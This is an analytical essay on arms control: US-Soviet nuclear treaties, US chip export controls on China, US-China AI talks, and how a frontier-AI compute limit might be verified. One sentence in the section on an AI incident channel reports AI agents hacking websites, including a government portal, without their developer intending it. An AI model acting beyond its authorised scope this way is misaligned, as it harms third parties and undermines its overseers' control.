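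## The United States and the Soviet Union: limits between equals

The United States and the Soviet Union could not force each other to disarm, and neither depended on the other's trade enough for sanctions to do it. Each had to accept limits on its own nuclear weapons to obtain limits on its rival's. They began with a ban on some nuclear tests in 1963, and their last treaty limits expired in February 2026.

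### The test ban of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He asked for no concession first and could resume testing if the Soviet Union took advantage, so his announcement closely resembled the first step in Osgood's graduated reciprocation. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty that month.

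The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it largely bore out the method. The timing supports him, but there were other influences. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had also agreed to hold talks in Moscow. An earlier pause in testing had ended badly in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests after almost three years. Kennedy's gesture probably helped two leaders who already wanted an agreement, so it is weaker evidence for the method than if it had persuaded a reluctant leader.

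The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both could detect tests in the atmosphere from abroad, partly by the fallout, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

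### Counting from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One restricted each country to two missile defence sites. The other set a five-year limit on building new launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

Satellites could count launchers because a missile silo takes many months to dig and submarines come from a few known shipyards. The Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies, so the SALT I negotiators limited what each country could count from orbit, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense.

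Both countries added thousands of warheads while keeping to the limits on launchers. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. Limiting warheads faced obstacles besides verification. The United States was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles, and the Nixon administration did not seek to ban them partly because its military chiefs would not have supported a ban, as Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note in *The Ratification Premium* (2018).

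### From walkout to treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and the United States would meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on both countries' missiles of this type.

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Moscow refused to give up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles that NATO had not yet deployed. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out.

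Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on these missiles, but Gorbachev insisted on a package that also restricted Reagan's planned space-based missile defence. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's history of the talks, the United States presented a draft treaty with a full set of inspections on 4 March, and by July the Soviet Union had accepted several of them in principle.

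The Soviet Union then demanded that the treaty cover American warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. Washington refused because the talks concerned only American and Soviet missiles. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, settled the matter by promising that West Germany would scrap its Pershing IAs.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries could keep the nuclear warheads and use them in other weapons.

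### Inspectors at the missile plants

In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspection of military exercises, and the INF Treaty went much further. The Federation of American Scientists gives the number of inspections through June 1994.

| Inspection | Purpose | Soviet or Russian, at US sites | US, at former Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers and locations of missiles | 34 | 117 |
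| Elimination | Watch missiles being destroyed | 109 | 137 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had ended its missile work | 27 | 100 |
| Short-notice | Check that missiles had not returned to former sites | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | Watch what left a missile plant | 279 | 290 |

Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for the next five. Both used their full quota in the first six years, making 105 inspections each. For continuous monitoring, each posted inspectors at one plant in the other's territory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that resembled part of the SS-20.

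A total ban made the inspectors' work easier than a cap would have, because any SS-20 outside the destruction schedule was a violation. Under a cap, they would have had to decide whether a missile they found was one of the permitted ones.

Washington became more cautious once Moscow was willing to admit inspectors. It had wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, but it dropped much of that demand in August 1987. The total ban made such visits less necessary, and American officials also did not want Soviet inspectors in their intelligence facilities and weapons factories. The danger of being inspected (e in the compliance inequality) therefore mattered to the United States as well as to insecure dictatorships.

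### Whether the deployment produced the bargain

Hawks credit the treaty to NATO's missile deployment. The Soviet Union refused the zero option when NATO had no missiles to trade, and accepted it after NATO had deployed hundreds in Europe. It gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In his memoirs, Gorbachev described the treaty as removing a pistol from his country's head, since the Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

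Doves point out that the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of talks, and that Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same missiles and made no deal. Doves think Gorbachev agreed because he thought the Soviet Union was safe with fewer weapons, and because meeting Reagan had persuaded him that the United States would not attack. He also made concessions that the deployment had not forced him to make. In 1985 he stopped nuclear tests for a year and a half, although the United States kept testing, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet army by 500,000 men.

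Soviet records are most informative about the decision in February 1987 to separate the INF missiles from the dispute over space weapons. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, recommended this in a memorandum of 25 February. According to notes of the Politburo's meeting the next day, Gorbachev argued that a large step of this kind would impress foreign opinion. Soviet scientists had also been telling him that the Soviet Union could counter American space weapons fairly cheaply. Nothing about the Pershings had changed that winter, so this evidence does not suggest that the government was giving way to a new threat.

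The records are still compatible with the hawks' argument. They explain why Gorbachev moved when he did, but he wanted the Pershings removed in return, and without American missiles in Europe the United States would have had nothing of the same kind to destroy. His remark about the pistol should be treated with some caution, since critics at home accused him of giving too much away and he had reason to stress what he had gained. Most plausibly, the deployment made an exchange possible, but it took a change of leader for one to happen. NATO had also offered the exchange from the beginning, so the Soviet Union had been told how the pressure could end.

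### What trade restrictions added

Economic pressure was separate from the missile deployment and came mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to agree which technologies to withhold from communist countries.

CoCom's export controls were meant to constrain the Soviet Union rather than to coerce it. Members did not offer to lift them in return for arms limits, so the controls gave Moscow no reason to accept any. The controls probably made Soviet computers and machine tools worse and more expensive, and Gorbachev worried about falling behind. But they did not prevent the Soviet Union from deploying more than 400 SS-20 launchers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway also evaded the controls and sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter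 submarine propellers.

The 1974 Jackson-Vanik amendment was an attempt at coercion. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wrote it to deny normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration, chiefly with Soviet Jews in mind. In January 1975 the Soviet Union responded by rejecting its 1972 trade agreement with the United States. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 in 1975. The law remained in force as the number rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when relations were better, and fell below 1,000 in 1984.

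The amendment made trade less useful for arms control. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had hoped that trade would give Moscow something to lose if it behaved badly, but Congress had now tied that benefit to a different demand. Congress was also slow to reward compliance. Russia allowed free emigration from the early 1990s, but Congress did not permanently exempt it from the amendment until 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. A government that remembered this would set r, its estimate of the chance of relief, rather low.

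### Why hawkish presidents pay less

American presidents also had to persuade the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz ask why hawks seem to find this easier. In their model, the president knows whether the rival will honour the treaty, but most senators do not. Each politician values an outcome at

**(1 − d) + g × d ÷ (d + f)**

Here d and f are the shares of resources that the United States and its rival devote to their armed forces, and g is how much the politician cares about the contest with the rival. A hawk has a high g. In the following invented example, both countries start by spending 0.2, and the treaty would cut each to 0.1.

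| | No treaty | Both cut | Only the US cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.45) | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Hawk (g = 1.25) | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.32 |

A dovish president does better with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators therefore learn little from his signature. A hawkish president would lose if the rival cheated, so his signature is evidence that he expects the rival to comply.

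A dovish president can fill the gap by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject, usually with extra military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement, even though they know the president won it with a concession, because the hawkish senator would have demanded more to support a bad treaty.

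They test the model on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Submarine and bomber programmes he wanted anyway | 88–2 for each agreement |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | About 4 per cent more for defence | Withdrawn after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Approved without opposition |
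| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Demands for higher defence spending grew during Carter's negotiations. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on defence, asked for real increases of 4 to 5 per cent when Carter had requested 3. Carter resisted for months, then largely gave in two weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. New START resembled SORT in its limits, but one Republican senator said he could not trust a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons to negotiate well.

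The four case studies fit the argument but cannot establish it, partly because the treaties differed in other ways. SORT relied on inspections that the Senate had already approved, while New START needed new ones. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Democratic senators have supported arms control whoever was president, so a Republican president needed to win over only his own party. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate hawkishness from a wish to deny the other party a victory. Either could explain why the Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Because of the premium, a treaty can also lead to more military spending elsewhere, so its headline cuts may overstate the two countries' restraint.

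### How INF ended

INF inspections stopped on 1 June 2001, as planned, but the ban continued. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the American finding that every missile of that type was illegal. Russia denied that the missile's range exceeded 500 km.

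According to American intelligence, Russia first flew the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, and only the two together showed that the weapon was banned. Inspections of old SS-20 bases might well have missed this too.

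In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built many missiles of the same kind. The sanctions were too small to be a fair test of economic pressure, but the case shows that a treaty between equals offers few remedies. The injured party can complain or leave, and leaving frees the other party to build openly.

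### What remains after New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried, which satellites could not do.

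Covid-19 halted the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023, after the United States had armed Ukraine. American officials still reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty expired, according to *After New START* (2026). They were less confident of this without inspections.

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "inappropriate in 2026". The argument has some force, since China is expanding its arsenal quickly. But China had about 620 warheads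 in January 2026, compared with Russia's 5,420 and America's 5,042, by the estimates in Watson's *«Jeder Nuklearstaat baut sein Atomwaffenarsenal aus»*, and observing the limits for another year would have left time to approach China.

The two governments lost about 2,000 notifications a year about the movement and status of weapons, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. They also lost New START's promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, which now do most of the checking. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that they still notify each other of missile launches and keep round-the-clock communication centres. These arrangements reduce the risk of a false alarm but do not reveal how many warheads either country has deployed. Both could load hundreds more warheads onto existing missiles,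 and satellites would have as much trouble counting them as they did in 1972.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying formal arms control talks would begin, Kommersant reported. A week later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said nobody had yet scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to Bashinform.

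The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. They could check much of each other's compliance by satellite, without inspectors. Like SALT I, the arrangement would not count warheads, and it would require little of China, but it would give the three governments a specific number to hold each other to.

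## Chip controls and talks between the United States and China

The United States restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China and has begun talks with China about artificial intelligence (AI). Both policies concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They resemble the sanctions and engagement used in the nuclear cases, but by December 2026 the United States had not used either to ask China for a verifiable limit on AI development.

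### How the controls work

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, usually on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies can export to China.

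The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, as do some slower ones. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data with each other quickly. Nvidia slowed those connections in the versions it sold to China, and a year later *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) removed the connection-speed condition.

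BIS also restricts the machines that factories use to make advanced chips. Only a few companies make the best ones, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the United States must either get their governments to cooperate or apply its own law to foreign products that rely on American technology. BIS extended that law to more equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). If these controls fail, China can eventually make its own advanced chips, and the limits on chip sales will matter much less.

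Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to firms on the Entity List, the American register of barred firms. A listed firm can try to buy through a subsidiary instead. In 2025, BIS wrote a rule to cover companies that are at least half owned by listed firms, but then suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Until recently a Chinese company could also rent chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting this, which The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected to take effect three days later. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have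 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, since BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power.

### Chips for minerals and money

The chip controls are meant to constrain China, as CoCom's were meant to constrain the Soviet Union. When the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened them in January 2026, it still cited the need to maintain American technological superiority. The United States has traded access to chips more than once, but never in exchange for a limit on AI.

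| Date | Change | Sought in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Nothing |
| October 2023 | More chips covered | Nothing |
| December 2024 | More machines covered | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Nothing at first; officials later called it a bargaining chip |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Rare earth magnets, by one official's account |
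| November 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries suspended | A trade truce |
| December 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H200 allowed | A quarter of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Rented computing power restricted | Nothing |

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the controls. It is poor at training large models but has the memory to run them well. In April 2025, during a tariff war, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that factories around the world need for magnets. In July the administration promised Nvidia its licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested this was a concession in exchange for magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*.

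The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese firms could buy the H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. Nvidia can send China no more than half as many H200s as it ships to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and buyers must keep out unauthorised remote users. These conditions protect American supply and restrict who uses the chips, but they do not require China to limit the models it trains on them.

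Few Chinese companies seem to have bought any of the chips. Washington approved about ten buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

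Beijing is largely responsible for this. It has restricted purchases of American chips, and Rhodium notes that China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules technically barred the H20 too. The Fudan researchers say China worries that chips passing through American laboratories could come back with backdoors, and that paying the revenue share would mean accepting American authority over China's supply chain. Trump said China simply wanted to develop its own chips. Both explanations are probably true, since fear of depending on the United States gives China good reason to develop its own chips.

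Many members of Congress want tighter controls. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their chips stay where they are supposed to be. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking machines. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, but the next Congress can reintroduce them. If Congress gives itself a say over licences, presidents will find it harder to promise China relief, just as the Jackson-Vanik amendment made it harder to promise relief to the Soviet Union.

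### Whether the controls have slowed China

Chinese companies seem short of compute. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reported struggling to improve its models without enough advanced chips. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He ran AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, so he is defending controls he worked on, but figures for 2025 also point to a large gap. According to Rhodium, US government sources thought Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make 200,000 of them in 2025, while others projected 700,000 or more. By July of that year, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest AI chips.

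The higher Huawei estimate includes parts that TSMC made. Huawei had obtained them through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, before American officials noticed. Smugglers have found other ways to evade the controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a ring based in Houston that had allegedly shipped H200s to China. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips.

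Chinese suppliers are gaining customers at home. According to the Fudan researchers, they provided more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek's latest model can run on Huawei chips. However, market share can exaggerate this progress. Suppose China buys a million foreign chips and 200,000 domestic ones, so that domestic suppliers have 17 per cent of the market. If controls cut foreign sales to 290,000, the domestic share rises to 41 per cent even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

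Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the measure. McGuire puts the gap at eight months. Stanford's AI Index, which the Fudan researchers cite, found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better. If the American model had a rating of 1,500, its lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. Models this close in ordinary conversation can still be further apart on hard tasks, such as long programming jobs or finding security flaws.

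Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes much of China's success to better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. Supporters of the controls attribute it to gaps in the controls. DeepSeek trained the model that startled American investors in early 2025 on Nvidia chips, some of which it could no longer legally buy by then. The White House also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

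There is good evidence that the controls have made compute scarcer in China, but only weak evidence that they have secured a large, lasting American lead. The new rule on rented chips may help to show whether leaks are the reason. If BIS enforces the rule and the gap between the best American and Chinese models has not widened by 2028, leaks will no longer be a convincing explanation.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

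American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By McGuire's account, the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Fudan researchers remember the exchange as professional and constructive. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when Trump returned to office.

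They came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals. Both governments share that interest, and pursuing it does not require either to restrain its own work.

Trump and Xi appear not to have signed a binding AI safety agreement in Beijing, despite a claim that they did. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said only that they had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. The Fudan researchers reviewed what both sides had disclosed and found that AI had not been a separate major item on the agenda. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced few major new deals of any kind.

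The AI agreement that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September was more specific. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House used almost the same words but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use the term, according to the same article, but it does not appear in China's text.

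Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the example of OpenAI, whose AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, without the company intending it. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that this was not an attack. A channel makes that possible, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. VOA pointed out that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet when he described it on 10 November.

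Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

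No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, carried by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer, and it does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

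The talks have produced a way to communicate and a shared principle about the use of weapons. Neither restricts how capable a model either country can build, and it is unclear whether either government wants that. Bessent plans to use the dialogue only to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump said in Shenzhen that week that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

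### The dispute over leverage

McGuire thinks pressure has to come first. In his view, China's leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about dangerous models, so they will reject any limit that stops them from catching up. He also thinks they don't fear punishment for breaking a limit. He would close the loopholes in the chip controls until the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it, and would keep its side of a bargain for fear of being caught. Until then, he would hold narrow talks about safety but refuse to discuss chips.

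McGuire calls this "maximum pressure", but the bargain differs from the one Pompeo offered Iran because the United States would not lift the controls. China would instead get limits on American AI. NATO's missile deployment of the 1980s is a closer precedent, because it gave the United States something of its own to trade away. However, NATO told Moscow at the outset which weapons it would give up and what it wanted in return. McGuire does not name the limits that Washington would accept, and a United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept any. He also concedes that China would have little leverage in the negotiation, so it would have little ability to hold Washington to the result.

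China might also respond by working harder on its own chips, as the spiral model predicts. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that the controls already help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. But loosening the controls may not be safe either. Rhodium points out that selling China better chips whenever Chinese chips improve rewards China for improving them. Rhodium also doubts that more sales would make China dependent on American technology, since Chinese companies will expect the next ban and prepare for it.

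Chatham House argues that chip controls will largely fail on their own because of smuggling, more efficient algorithms and reversals in US policy. It proposes adding controls on who can use frontier models and on access through the cloud, coordinated with allies. This is a reasonable argument against relying on chip controls to hold China back, but a weaker one against using them in a bargain, because a country may want a penalty lifted even if it hasn't stopped the country's programme. Oil sanctions did not stop Iran from installing centrifuges, but Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme to get the sanctions lifted.

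China's behaviour is better evidence that chips are losing their bargaining value. In 2024 its diplomats used the Geneva talks to complain about the controls. In May 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed them in Beijing, although Trump gave contradictory accounts. China is now turning down H200s, so an offer of more would be a weak inducement.

China still has some interest in relief from the controls. When BIS restricted rented computing power, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trivium thinks Beijing can live with the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly tighten them. If so, Washington could still win some concession by relaxing the new rule. It might get more by relaxing controls on chipmaking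 machines, which would help China towards the self-sufficiency it wants, but American officials have most reason to keep those controls.

The Fudan researchers would make chips the main issue in the relationship, calling them the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both governments' sincerity. They expect progress through technical talks on one problem at a time, and they say China will not accept conditional licences in place of fair market access. They do not suggest any limit on Chinese AI in return, so Washington has no obvious reason to agree.

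China has reason to doubt that it could earn relief. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the November rule to domestic politics and rivalry between American departments. He had some grounds for this, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. In the compliance inequality, r for an AI limit is now close to zero because no American official has said which limit would end which control. Tighter controls may still slow China down, but they give Beijing no reason to accept a limit until Washington offers to lift a specific control in return.

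## Whether the pattern carries over to frontier AI

Most of the nuclear cases involved powerful states pressing a weaker one to give up a capability that some of them kept. Limits on frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead the field and could not easily force each other to stop. The American-Soviet treaties are the better guide to a deal between them. If they agreed, they would want every other country to follow, and for that stage the better guide is the pressure on South Korea, Libya and Iran.

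### The terms of the bargain

In the compliance inequality, a state accepts a limit when r × (c + b) is greater than v + e. The value of the programme, v, is likely to be high for AI, because models that help an army or a spy agency can also be sold to businesses. South Korea could give up its reprocessing plant and still generate nuclear power, but a country that stopped training better models would lose commercial benefits along with military ones.

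But part of v is the fear of falling behind, and a limit on both countries removes some of that fear. In an invented example, sanctions cost China 3, inducements are worth 2 and the chance of relief is 0.8, so the left-hand side is 4. If v is 10 and the danger of inspection is 1, China refuses a limit that applies only to itself. But if 8 of that 10 is fear of an American lead, a mutual limit that China trusts cuts v to 2, and China accepts it.

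The United States has less to fear because it is ahead in AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a large enough lead would be lasting and decisive, the leader has little reason to join even an agreement that requires only advance warning of large training runs. The nuclear powers didn't have to solve this problem in the NPT because it let them keep their weapons.

Chip controls already impose a cost, c, on China. No country can impose a comparable cost on the United States, although China's restrictions on rare earths show that it too has something to withhold.

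The United States could also offer chips as the relief. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would keep any chips delivered, much as Ukraine kept the reactor fuel it received for its warheads. This makes chips a more believable offer to China than a promise that a future president could cancel, but a more dangerous one for the United States if China breaks the deal. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce that risk, as instalments reduced Ukraine's.

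The danger of inspection, e, is different for frontier AI than it was for Iran or Iraq. Inspectors confirming the size of a training run might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them, the network traffic and the work itself. Daley notes that the answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support its military, and how a leading company runs its most valuable process. Better AI increases this danger, because a rival could later extract more secrets from records it had already collected.

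Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. He proposes designing each check so that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state.

### What governments could limit

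The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and requiring approval for runs above 10²². They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The ban would therefore prevent companies from repeating training runs they have already completed, though they could keep using existing models.

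The same proposal would require governments to locate existing chips and track new ones. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the giant data centres of the leading companies.

Other limits would require less. Daley considers an agreement that lets both countries train whatever they like as long as they declare large runs in advance and accept monitoring. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. The leading companies would give up much less under these rules than under a ban, so v would be lower, but the rules would also restrain them less.

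A limit on training is easier to check than a limit on use. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To stop anyone using a dangerous model, inspectors would therefore have to find very small groups of chips. For this reason Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments have to act before developers train such a model. Governments would then have to make large sacrifices before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

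### Why a limit on compute weakens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each delivering about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That rate is an assumption, equal to about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical peak. The run takes:

**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days**

If developers find training methods that are three times as efficient over the next year, an equally capable model will need only a third of the compute. The same chips could then train it in about 48 days.

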